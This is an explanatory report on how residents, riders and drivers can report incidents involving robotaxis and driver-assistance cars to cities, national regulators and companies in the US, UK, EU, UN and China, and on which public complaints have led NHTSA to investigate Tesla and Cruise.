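Texas law bars cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of automated vehicles. But cities still run the streets, the fire engines and the phone lines that residents already use, so people tend to call the city when a robotaxi blocks a bus lane, even if another body is the right one to call.

San Francisco uses the reports as evidence when it talks to companies and state regulators. A resident who contacts 311 gets a tracking number and can follow the case online, which is more than the California DMV's form offers. However, the city can't order the company to act. It can only show the DMV or the CPUC that the same problem keeps happening.

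Austin has a more direct arrangement with the companies. Residents can call 311 or choose "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues" on its website, and staff pass incidents that endanger the public to the relevant operator. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* says that several operators have given the city an open line of communication. But in a newspaper story that Off the Kuff quotes, officials complained that the companies are reluctant to engage publicly with local leaders. A company may readily take a call about one badly parked car but not want to discuss its record at a council meeting, and Texas law doesn't require it to do either.

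Austin also publishes its reports, which makes it unusually open. Staff compile a log from 311 requests and reports from other city departments, and update it on Mondays except holidays. The log can include events that never appear in federal crash data, such as a car ignoring a police officer's hand signals. It leaves out incidents that nobody reported to the city, including those that people posted only on social media. Staff do not check whether the reports are true, so the log is better for finding problems than for measuring them.

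Even so, the log helps show what the city has to deal with. Robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored directions from Austin police in 25% of the incidents reported between July 2023 and June 2026, according to Off the Kuff. Most of these would not have counted as crashes, and many would probably fall short of the state's serious-injury threshold, so without the city's log there might be no public record of them.

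Cities can still enforce some ordinary rules of the road. Local police in Texas may enforce traffic law against driverless cars as they do against human drivers, and parking officers can write tickets. Dnistran reports in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* that Waymo incurred $9,325 in parking fines in Austin after arriving there in 2024. The fines ranged from $20 to $519, and the largest was for parking in a space reserved for disabled people. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars received more than 600 parking tickets and other citations in 2024, totaling over $65,000.

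That comes to a little over $100 per citation in San Francisco, which is trivial for a company of Waymo's size. One Austin council member has suggested raising fines for robotaxi violations to about $50,000. The blog's author likes the idea but doubts it would survive in court, with good reason, since the state bans local regulation.

### Example: a near miss on a crosswalk

Suppose a woman is halfway across a marked crosswalk at seven on a Tuesday evening when a robotaxi drives through, a metre in front of her. It doesn't touch her and she isn't hurt. Because there was no impact, the company need not report it to NHTSA. What happens next depends on the city and on whom she tells:

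| Where she reports it | What staff do with the report | The most it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | They can investigate even if she doesn't know the company, and may contact her if she leaves her details | Restriction or suspension of the company's driving permit |
| CPUC | They receive it as a complaint or comment about the passenger service | Action against the company's permission to carry passengers |
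| San Francisco 311 | They review it and can raise it with the company or the state; she can track the case | A change by the company, or action by the state |
| Texas DMV | They decide whether serious injury was likely, and may close the case if she can't identify the car | Restriction, suspension or revocation of the company's authorisation |
| Austin 311 | They can add it to the public log and pass it to the operator | A change that the company makes voluntarily |

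In San Francisco, she should probably file with both the DMV and 311. The DMV can act against the company, and the city can combine her report with others from the same junction. If she has only thirty seconds, AV Watch will forward a short version to the DMV, and she can add her phone number in case the DMV has questions. A police officer at the corner could also send the company a notice of noncompliance.

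In Austin, the outcome of her complaint to the state may depend on the car's speed. If the car was going 35 miles an hour, she could reasonably argue that it was likely to cause serious injury, since it might have killed her if she had been a step further forward. If it was going at walking pace, the department would probably close the case, even though the car failed to give way in both cases. She should therefore describe the speed and distance as exactly as she can, because staff need those details most and "didn't stop" leaves them out.

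She also needs the licence plate. If she was too shaken to read it, the Texas DMV may close her complaint, although the company could quite possibly find the car from the time and place. Calling Austin 311 would still be worthwhile, because city staff could pass those details to the company and ask it to check the recording.

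## How do other countries collect reports from the public?

A pedestrian who is nearly hit by a robotaxi in San Francisco or Austin can report it to any of several public bodies that take reports about driverless cars, but in London or Paris she would probably struggle to find one. British and European lawmakers have given most of the work of overseeing driverless cars to manufacturers and government inspectors. China lets anyone complain about a defective car, but its system suits owners better than bystanders.

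### Britain

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Britain's transport secretary can authorise a vehicle for automated use if it can drive itself safely and legally. The minister must then monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, compare it with a published statement of safety principles, and report the conclusions after each reporting period. The minister must choose monitoring arrangements that he or she considers "effective and proportionate", so these could include counting complaints from cyclists or rely almost entirely on company data.

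The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*, which became the Act, also contained a power to require reports from police and local authorities. A minister could use such a power to learn about a resident's complaint to the council, if the council had recorded it. Austin's staff already log 311 calls about robotaxis, so keeping such records is feasible.

The transport secretary must also appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents, who has to be a civil servant. The inspectors' main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of these vehicles, and under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. *Beyond the green light*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the proposed body as independent and modelled on the branches that investigate air, rail and marine accidents. Inspectors can require people to hand over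 information or material, and can order them not to disturb evidence. If a pedestrian's account conflicts with the company's, an inspector can demand the recording.

*In use monitoring of AVs*, a paper from the British transport research company TRL, proposes that investigators collect evidence at the scene, elsewhere and through interviews. A pedestrian would mostly take part as a witness. Investigators would spend more time on patterns across incidents as data accumulated. Reports from the public could help them find those patterns, if somebody collected the reports.

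Most of this is not operating yet. The official text marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning it is not in force. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and the government is still preparing it after a consultation in 2025. The government plans to have the necessary secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

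Britain does not appear to have a public form for reporting automated vehicles. Someone who sees a test car drive dangerously can call the police, as with any other car. For safety defects in ordinary vehicles, the government advises people to tell the manufacturer first, and to contact the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency if the manufacturer handles the report badly. That advice is reasonable for a car's owner but not much use to a cyclist who does not know whether to write to the company that built the car, the one that wrote the software or the one that runs the service.

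The government could still add a channel for public reports. Its call for evidence on the rest of the framework opened on December 4, 2025, and closed on March 5, 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), describes continuing checks on whether vehicles still drive safely and legally, and sanctions ranging from compliance notices and fines to the withdrawal of an authorisation. A public reporting form would fit easily into those checks, because a car that passed its tests might drive unsafely after a later software update.

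The UK Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* invited responses from road users, first responders and people with accessibility needs, among others. Shoosmiths notes that it also asked how to balance openness about investigations against protecting sensitive data and commercial interests. That balance will determine how much witnesses can learn about what investigators concluded from their evidence.

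### The European Union

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Once a manufacturer has approval for its ADS, it must keep reporting to the authorities:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports | Who receives the report |
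|---|---|---|
| Without delay | Collisions with the ADS engaged in which someone needs medical assistance, an air bag deploys or damage exceeds a threshold | Vehicle approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
| Within one month | Problems the manufacturer needs to remedy, such as driving outside the approved conditions or failing to reach a safe stop | The same bodies |
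| Every year | Totals per hour or kilometre for these and other problems, including cyber security, user errors, maintenance and tampering | The authority that approved the system, which shares the report with the others |

The one-month reports cover more than the American Standing General Order, because a car can drive outside its approved conditions without hitting anything. In November 2026, for example, Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. If their approval had excluded such zones, the EU rules would have required the manufacturer to report the event even though nobody was hurt.

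It is less clear whether manufacturers must report near misses. The regulation defines a "non-critical occurrence" broadly enough to include an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision. But the list of reportable events does not include near misses as a separate item, so how many are reported to the authorities probably depends on how each manufacturer interprets the list.

The regulation also leaves unclear how far manufacturers must consider reports from the public. It defines in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects "and data from other sources". Those sources could include a rider's phone call or a resident's video, but the definition doesn't name any. Reportable events include safety-critical ones "known to the manufacturer", a much vaguer test than NHTSA's definition of notice, which includes unverified claims.

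The list has an item on users, but its examples are user errors, misuse and the prevention of misuse. If passengers keep misusing the vehicle, the manufacturer must therefore include this in its yearly report. It is less obvious where a passenger's complaint that the vehicle dropped her off in a cycle lane would fit.

A member of the public in the EU could write to a national authority. The EU's general law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, requires market surveillance authorities to consider substantiated complaints when they check vehicles. The law applies to every kind of vehicle, though, and the EU does not appear to have a public complaint form specifically for automated ones.

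Authorities can ask a manufacturer for the data behind its reports, which helps them check what the company has told them. But the clause that allows this doesn't clearly cover events the company left out. If a resident described an unreported near miss, officials might need other legal powers to obtain any recording of it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the reporting duties. It made unlimited production of self-parking cars possible. For other driverless vehicles, the EU still allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year, roughly the number of robotaxis Tesla had in Texas alone by November.

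The amended text also requires manufacturers to set up safety management arrangements with other organisations that help put the system into use, including service providers where relevant. Riders will usually complain to the company whose app they used, which may not be the manufacturer that has to report. If those arrangements don't cover complaints, the operator could receive a warning and not pass it on to the manufacturer.

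### The United Nations regulation

Manufacturer-led reporting is likely to spread beyond the EU. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards voted for an international regulation on driverless systems. The regulation is not yet in force, although Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the vote as adoption. In a July 30 notice to member countries, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft, with the provisional number 185.

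Countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force around January 30, 2027. It won't take effect in countries that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

This regulation relies heavily on monitoring. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its drafters relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and evidence from the road. Manufacturers must supply the road evidence too, by continuously monitoring and reporting performance, as UN News (2026) explains. An authority that has approved a system largely on the manufacturer's argument will then depend on the manufacturer for the evidence to check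 it.

Officials are already working on revisions. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the European Commission proposed more measurable classes of reportable events, confidentiality rules for shared data and a clearer process for turning findings into repairs, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. Britain pointed out that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent. Because each company classifies its own events, two manufacturers could read the same definition differently and produce figures that can't be compared.

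The Commission also presented research on detecting danger from driving data rather than complaints. The researchers used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832.

Those are good scores for such simple measures, although near misses may be harder to pick out than crashes. Measures of distance would also miss some failures that a bystander can see. For example, a robotaxi that ignores a police officer's raised hand may still keep a safe distance from everything around it.

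### China

China's 2012 regulation on vehicle recalls gives any person or organisation the right to complain directly to the government about a vehicle defect. It requires the authority in charge, now the State Administration for Market Regulation, to publish a phone number, email address and postal address for complaints. Pedestrians have the same right as owners, but they have to frame what they saw as a possible product defect.

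Much of what bothers people about robotaxis doesn't look like a defect. In 2024, Wuhan residents complained that Baidu's Apollo Go cars drove too slowly and held up traffic. An engineer might consider this cautious, and a recall regulator would have little reason to intervene unless the slowness was dangerous. City officials are better placed to handle these complaints because they oversee the streets and the local service. China does not appear to have a national channel specifically for public reports about automated vehicles.

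Chinese manufacturers may soon have reporting duties like those in the UN rules. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working group that her country's regulation builds on the draft global rules, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Reporting to the regulator or to the manufacturer

If a driverless shuttle brakes late and stops a hand's width from a cyclist, the cyclist can tell the regulator, or tell the manufacturer and rely on it to pass the report on.

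If he writes to the regulator, officials get his account in his own words, and the company can't screen it out as unimportant. But officials don't have the recording, so they have to work out which vehicle he means, ask the company for data and decide whether the case is worth pursuing, while other complaints wait. Complaints also don't show how far the shuttles drove, so officials can't tell from them whether ten near misses are a lot.

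If the cyclist tells the manufacturer, its engineers can find the moment in the recordings and may fix the fault within days. They can also count similar events across the fleet and divide by the distance driven. But the company decides whether the event was an emergency manoeuvre or ordinary braking. Under the EU rules, his report may reach the authority only as part of a yearly rate per kilometre, and he can't check whether it was counted.

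The manufacturer-led design also gives companies a reason to make complaining difficult. A company that makes it easy will learn of more events and may have to report more of them, so a competitor that hides its phone number can look safer in the authority's figures. If all those figures come from the companies, the authority can't easily tell whether a company has fewer incidents or just hears about fewer.

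NHTSA receives both complaints from the public and reports from companies, although its Standing General Order requires companies to report only crashes. It can check the complaints for crashes missing from a company's reports and ask the company why. EU authorities receive reports of a wider range of events from manufacturers, but they have no comparable supply of public reports about automated vehicles to check the manufacturers' reports against.

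Manufacturer reports are probably the better main source, because the cars record far more than passers-by see. Letting the public report directly to the regulator would still be an easy way to check them. The regulator would need a short form that asks for the time, the place and any photos, and the power to demand the car's recording of the event even if the company had not reported it.

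## What happens to feedback given to the company?

A company can check a report against its own recordings, but it rarely has to tell the sender what it found. Waymo and Tesla make it fairly easy to send feedback, but they have revealed much less about what their engineers do with it.

### Robotaxi riders

Waymo riders can leave feedback at any time through the app's Help tab. According to Waymo's *Feedback* page, the app attaches a timestamp and a screenshot, and riders can add photos. Waymo invites comments on the driving, the route, the pickup and how the car behaves around pedestrians and cyclists. It prefers a separate message for each problem. It also asks for a rating at the end of each trip.

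The company says its team "regularly reviews" these comments, but it doesn't promise to answer them. Riders who want an answer can contact support instead, using the button on the car's screen or by phone, chat or email. Support is always open, and Waymo's *Contact Support* page says people who email through the app can expect a reply within 24 hours. The person who replies may be able to arrange a refund but not know why the car stopped in a bus lane.

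Ratings are better for spotting trends than for finding faults. Digital Trends described a set of 2019 Waymo ratings in which 47% of those from San Francisco were below five stars, a higher share than in Phoenix. The company can infer from such a gap that something is worse in San Francisco, but engineers need the comments to find out what. Those comments mentioned odd drop-off points, indirect routes and shaky driving.

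### People outside the car

Bystanders can comment on Waymo's driving by choosing the feedback option on its general web form. Waymo asks where the car was and when, but not for a licence plate, so it requires less information than the Texas DMV. Waymo says it will do its best to get back to people who leave their name and email address.

Waymo's *How can we help you?* page has a separate form for collisions. Witnesses and people in the crash can use it, and Waymo says its team will contact them soon. A message sent this way also counts as notice under the Standing General Order.

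Residents can phone if a robotaxi is blocking their driveway. San José Spotlight's *Fact Brief* lists two numbers: Waymo's support line, 1-844-261-3753, and a Google line, 1-877-503-0840, where callers can also ask for someone to move the car.

Following up on a report may be harder than making one. Motor1 describes a driver who says that Waymo gave him a case number after a crash, but that staff couldn't find his details when he called. Nobody appears to have verified his account, and he hadn't filed a police report.

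### Owners of cars with driver assistance

Tesla collects feedback when a driver takes over from the system. Its test drivers once had a button that sent the company a "snapshot" of what had just happened. Tesla later added voice notes. Its release notes, quoted by Teslarati, called these anonymous, so owners who send them are unlikely to get a personal reply.

Tesla has not confirmed what else the car sends with the message. Not Tesla App guesses in *FSD Beta v11* that the car sends camera footage and driving data, as the site believes the snapshot button did. That would make sense, because an engineer could do little with a voice message alone.

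Drivers used to be able to ignore Tesla's request for feedback, which disappeared after a few seconds. Electrek reports that since a software update in late April 2026, the request has stayed on the screen until the driver records a note or picks a reason (navigation, preference, discomfort or critical). The reasons don't always fit, and ArenaEV says drivers often pick one at random to clear the screen. Tesla now gets more answers, but some are worthless, and a driver who has just taken control in an emergency has to deal with a pop-up.

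The prompt also appears only when the driver steps in. If the car rolls through a stop sign and the driver doesn't intervene, the driver isn't asked about it.

### From a report to a software change

Waymo has described parts of the path from a report to a change in the car, mostly in documents from 2020 to 2022. Some of the links between those parts are guesswork:

1. **The report marks a moment.** Waymo confirms this for riders, whose feedback carries a timestamp. For bystanders, the company has to work out which car was at that place and time.
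2. **Staff read the report and classify it.** Waymo confirms that staff read feedback. Waymo (2020) described an insights team that collects riders' comments and discusses them with colleagues in engineering, design and operations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) covers a Field Safety Program that takes concerns from riders and the public. Waymo doesn't appear to have published the rules for deciding which reports matter.
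3. **Engineers retrieve the recording.** They can do this, since Waymo keeps driving logs and uses them for testing. It hasn't confirmed how often an ordinary comment leads anyone to open one.
4. **Engineers reproduce the event in simulation.** Waymo confirms that it turns logs from public roads into test scenarios and runs new software on old logs. It hasn't confirmed how many of those scenarios began with a report from the public.
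5. **Engineers change the software or a map, then test and release it.** Waymo confirms that it changes its service because of feedback, but its two examples from 2020 are modest. It added messages explaining unexpected routes, and it told riders more precisely where the car might pull over. Both changed what riders knew about the trip, and neither required the car to drive differently.

Waymo (2021) said that its team reviewed all rider feedback and used it to improve the service, and acknowledged that many riders were curious about how it did so.

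The fourth step is hard because the simulation has to predict how people would react to the new software's driving. Suppose a cyclist reports that a robotaxi braked late and made him swerve. The log records how he reacted to the late braking, but if the new software brakes two seconds earlier, he might not swerve at all. Waymo builds models of such reactions, but it accepts that predicting the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists adds uncertainty. A fix that works in simulation might therefore fail on the street.

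New software also has to do well in situations nobody complained about. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo compared its system with a model of a human driver and judged the results for whole groups of scenarios. In one case, a proposed release had more simulated contacts than the previous version. Waymo did no further testing because the new version braked where the old one had passed closely and still met the criteria. Engineers who fix the cyclist's problem may have to accept a slightly worse result somewhere else.

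### What 16 owners said about feedback

The best evidence from people who might give feedback is a small interview study of owners of cars with driver assistance. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers for 45 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants through social media, a research volunteering site and flyers at charging stations, and required at least six months' experience with the car. Twelve drove Teslas, and 13 were men. The researchers asked what the drivers did when the car behaved strangely, and whether they knew of any way to tell the manufacturer.

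Most participants in the study had never tried to give structured feedback about a failure. Only one, a Tesla owner in North Carolina (P16), described actively using a feedback tool built into the car. His car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his house, so he kept pressing the snapshot button. Eventually an update arrived and the car handled the road better.

He thought his snapshots had helped, but he couldn't be sure. The car never showed him what data it had sent, and nobody told him whether an engineer had looked at it. Other owners with gravel roads might have sent better examples, or Tesla might have improved the software for some unrelated reason. A reference number and a short note when the case closed would have answered most of these questions. The researchers also suggest letting drivers describe an incident and then track whether similar situations improve.

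One of the other drivers described a construction site where the painted lane line ran under a concrete barrier, and he had to grab the wheel to steer away from it. Another said her car braked suddenly at 75 miles an hour, perhaps because of shadows from overpasses. None of them knew whether other owners had the same trouble. The researchers asked everyone for their car's data logs, but only one owner could share Tesla logs, which California's privacy law let her request.

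Not all of the drivers' suggestions were good. One driver wanted the car to roll through stop signs when nobody else was around. A company that acted on every such request would please its cars' owners but put pedestrians at greater risk. So engineers have to treat feedback as evidence of what happened, but be more careful with drivers' explanations and proposed fixes.

The study had only 16 participants, mostly men in Teslas, so it can't show how common any of this is. It also came out before Tesla made its prompt compulsory, so more owners must be sending feedback now. The prompt doesn't solve P16's problem, though, because an owner who picks "discomfort" from a menu still doesn't learn what Tesla did about it.

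### Complaint totals and early warning reporting

Large manufacturers must share some information about the complaints they receive with NHTSA. Under early warning reporting, which resulted from a law Congress passed in 2000, they send the agency figures every quarter so that it can spot defects sooner. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) says the agency uses trends in this information, along with its other data, to decide whether to open a defect investigation.

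The rules for cars and other light vehicles, as FindLaw reproduced them in January 2025, apply to manufacturers that make, sell or import at least 5,000 a year in the United States. They must report to NHTSA the number of consumer complaints about each make, model and model year, sorted by component. If a hundred owners complain about the brakes on one model, NHTSA receives the number 100 under the code for brakes but not the complaints themselves, so it can't see whether sixty of them mention the same kind of junction.

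Complaints about automated driving fit these codes badly. There are codes for steering, speed control, forward collision avoidance and lane departure prevention, but none for an ADS. A complaint about sudden braking might go under forward collision avoidance, but it is much less clear where to put one about a car that ignored a police officer. Manufacturers can use a catch-all code for deaths and injuries that don't fit the list, but they can leave an ordinary complaint out of the totals if no code fits and there was no fire or rollover.

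NHTSA's *§ 579.4 Terminology* (2011) defines a consumer complaint as a communication of any kind from a consumer "(or other person)" about a product's unsatisfactory performance or a possible defect, so a phone call from a bystander, such as a pedestrian, could count. A Tesla owner's voice note might count too, although the definition covers messages to the parts of a company that handle consumer matters, and Tesla might argue that its engineers don't handle them.

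A vague report may still be excluded, because the rules require "minimal specificity", which for a vehicle means the make, model and model year. This can rule out serious cases. When a member of the public sent NHTSA details of 36 additional fatal crashes involving lorry trailers, the agency found that only 12 identified the trailer precisely enough.

Small fleets are a bigger gap. Manufacturers below the threshold of 5,000 vehicles, and companies that make equipment rather than vehicles, have to report only incidents in which someone died. Zoox's federal exemption covers at most 2,500 robotaxis a year, so Zoox would fall below the threshold if it built no other vehicles. A company that fits its driving system to another manufacturer's cars might count as an equipment maker. In either case, the totals that NHTSA receives would not include complaints about near misses.

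The public can't easily check the totals either. In older guidance on early warning reporting, NHTSA said it would treat the complaint data as confidential.

### Do sensor logs make feedback unnecessary?

An engineer might reasonably ask why public feedback matters when a robotaxi records everything. Its sensors measure distances to the centimetre, whereas a frightened pedestrian may get the street wrong.

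The engineer is mostly right about collisions and hard braking in a robotaxi, but the argument is weaker for cars that people own. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Tesla says poor phone coverage or damaged equipment can stop it from capturing some events. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. NHTSA's crash forms have a field for how the company first heard of a crash, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) lists complaints, the police and the car's own data link among the possible sources.

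A complete recording doesn't help much if nobody knows which part to watch. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter come to roughly 27,000 hours of driving a day, and watching it all once would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The company has to rely on software to flag moments for review, based on events that engineers have thought of, such as sharp braking. The software may not flag a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus.

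Waymo checked whether its collision tests covered enough scenarios by reviewing events in which a trained specialist had taken over the car and a simulation showed that it would otherwise have crashed. The tests covered most of these events, but Waymo concluded that it needed continuing feedback from the road to find situations it hadn't imagined. Those specialists were in the car, but in a robotaxi without one, a rider or passer-by may be the only person there to notice that something is wrong.

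The senators' letter cites a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla workers, who labeled objects in video from customers' cars, described clips of cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and nearly hit children. The example supports both sides, because the cars recorded those events without anyone complaining, as the engineer would expect, but people had to watch the clips to see how bad the events were.

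Human reports and logs therefore work best together. One resident's call about the school bus can alert engineers to a problem, and they can then search the logs to see whether it happened once or four hundred times. Companies could show how much these calls add by publishing the share of faults they first learned about from a person.

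## Which public reports have changed how the cars drive or where they run?

Companies rarely reveal which fixes began with a message from the public, so the best place to look is NHTSA's investigation notices, which count complaints separately from other reports. Complaints from the public have led NHTSA to open or widen several investigations. It is much harder to find a change to the cars that would not have happened without those complaints.

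### Phantom braking in Teslas

In late 2021 a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars had braked on the highway for no visible reason while a driver assistance feature was on, a problem owners called "phantom braking". NHTSA (2022) opened a preliminary evaluation on February 16, 2022, about three months after the trend began. By then it had received 354 complaints in nine months, about one for every 1,200 of the cars concerned. The agency's staff had noticed the trend while reviewing complaints about Level 2 systems, so the investigation resulted from owners' reports rather than a crash.

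The complaints described similar events. A car typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA asked Tesla for its own data in 2022 and again in 2024. According to NHTSA's closing document (2026), Tesla had 25,731 reports of the problem and the agency had received 1,182 complaints, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. Tesla apparently already knew about most of what owners had told the government. Some of its data also fitted the timing of its decision in mid-2021 to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone.

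In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce unexpected braking. Reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed its investigation without a recall on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it. It had found no collisions, and the cars had not left their lanes or come to a complete stop. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

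Owners probably helped change the cars, but more through Tesla than through NHTSA. The first update came out the same month the investigation opened, so Tesla's engineers had probably started work on it earlier. One owner in Perry and Ammari's 2026 study described similar braking, so the problem may not be entirely fixed.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened another Tesla investigation, into how Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility, such as glare or fog. The case involved no complaints, but it went further than the investigation into braking, which had over a thousand complaints but no injuries. NHTSA later upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis because of nine crashes, one of them fatal, which it knew about from Tesla, crash reports and the media.

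### Red lights and wrong lanes under Full Self-Driving

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic law while Full Self-Driving was engaged. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening notice from NHTSA (2025) counts 58 incidents, and the public supplied most of them:

| | Complaints to NHTSA | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 44 | 11 | 3 |
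| Incidents with a crash or fire | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| People injured | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Failing to handle a red light properly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Using the wrong lane at a junction | 6 | 4 | 1 |

NHTSA combines company and media reports when it counts crashes and injuries. The table attributes all the crashes and injuries to company reports, because companies file under the Standing General Order only after a crash and there were as many crashes as company reports. Some incidents involved more than one kind of violation, so the last three rows don't add up to the totals.

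Three-quarters of the incidents involved no crash. Crash reports alone would have shown NHTSA six cars running red lights and only two entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way. The complaints described driving into opposing lanes just as often as running red lights. When an owner grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash, the company has no crash to report, so the owner may be the regulator's only source for this kind of failure.

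In the three media reports, journalists described their own experience of the system. NHTSA lists a MotorTrend long-term review of a Model Y, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a test drive for Forbes.

Eight weeks later, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports (NHTSA, 2025). It asked how many similar complaints Tesla had received and how far customers had driven with the system on, which would let investigators work out a rate. For each crash, it wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. It also asked whether Tesla planned a recall and, if not, why not.

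Tesla has made at least one change, at an intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents happened. NHTSA's work with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority suggested that the cars might repeat the mistake there, and the agency understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem. NHTSA did not describe the fix, but it later asked Tesla which map data each car was using, so Tesla may have corrected a map. The police and the crash reports probably contributed more to the change than the complaints did.

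The wider question of Tesla's traffic violations is unresolved. In October 2026, a year into the investigation, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed them among the company's regulatory troubles. Tesla doesn't seem to have become more cautious. Within days after the investigation began, it introduced "Mad Max", a driving profile that ignores speed limits when the driver selects it, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026).

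### The Cruise videos

A bystander usually has less to offer than an owner, unless she has filmed the car. The best-known examples of such footage are the two Reddit clips in NHTSA's 2023 investigation of Cruise. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that in one, a Cruise car steered towards someone walking a dog before it braked, and the walker stopped and pulled back on the leash. The other showed the near miss with two mothers and their children, after which the car drove on.

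NHTSA opened its case on October 16, 2023 (NHTSA, 2023). It would probably have done so even without the clips, since Cruise had also reported two crashes that injured pedestrians, including the dragging. But the clips gave investigators a reason to ask how the cars behaved around people they didn't hit. Four days after opening the case, NHTSA wrote to Cruise and gave it a week to hand over all its video of both events, from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after.

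Cruise replied publicly that its cars had been tracking every pedestrian in both clips and that it had made improvements to give people more space. If it had, the clips may have prompted the change, but Cruise described the improvements as part of its continuous work on the technology and didn't credit the clips.

Cruise gave NHTSA 2,759 reports from its own files on how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions. It classed 1,113 of them as conflicts with pedestrians, five of which had ended in a collision. The closing document from NHTSA (2025) lists just one complaint made directly to the agency. The complaint form requires a vehicle identification number, which must have kept some people away.

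In November 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person underneath it while trying to pull over, the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a collision. That recall ended the case, but it did not address the driving near crosswalks that people had filmed. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, Cruise had shut down, and the agency never ruled on whether the cars had been driving too close to people on crosswalks.

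### Speeding Tesla robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen cars, and many people filmed them. Wccftech's *NHTSA Has Reportedly Approached Tesla As Its Robotaxis Violated Lane Discipline* describes a 12-second clip in which a robotaxi swerved repeatedly towards the wrong lane, entered it, and crossed a double yellow line to get back. Sawyer Merritt, an influencer who covers Tesla, filmed another robotaxi driving 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone.

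By Wednesday, NHTSA was already seeking information from Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). The head of NHTSA's defects office sent a follow-up letter on July 1, and the agency's staff asked to ride in the cars. Tesla answered in meetings at the end of July but asked NHTSA to keep its response confidential. No public version was available, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

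The videos led to an answer from Tesla within about five weeks, but the people who posted them couldn't read it. Nothing NHTSA has published shows what Tesla did. It may have changed the software as a result, or it may have told the agency that driving 35 mph in a 30 mph zone was normal for the traffic.

A formal petition from September 2026, DP26010, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the lower speed limit in school zones when it is in force. It covers model-year 2026 Model Ys and Cybercabs, which the agency estimates at 1,000 vehicles.

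The four incidents in the file NHTSA (2026) opened on October 9 are three social media videos and one complaint. Infobae and UA.News both describe the four incidents as additional to the videos, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. The complaint could be the petition itself, because the agency filed the petition under a number in the same format as its complaints. None of the incidents involved a crash or an injury.

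Three videos could still be enough to justify an investigation. If the software that sets a robotaxi's speed misreads one flashing school sign, other cars in the fleet may do the same. Tesla's logs would show how fast each car was going. On October 19, La Opinión reported that the petition was still under review, with a decision due by January 21, 2027.

NHTSA may miss its January 2027 deadline. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* describes a petition that NHTSA opened in June 2023 and denied on December 4, 2026, almost three and a half years later. That decision took so long partly because the petitioner kept sending new material until mid-2025.

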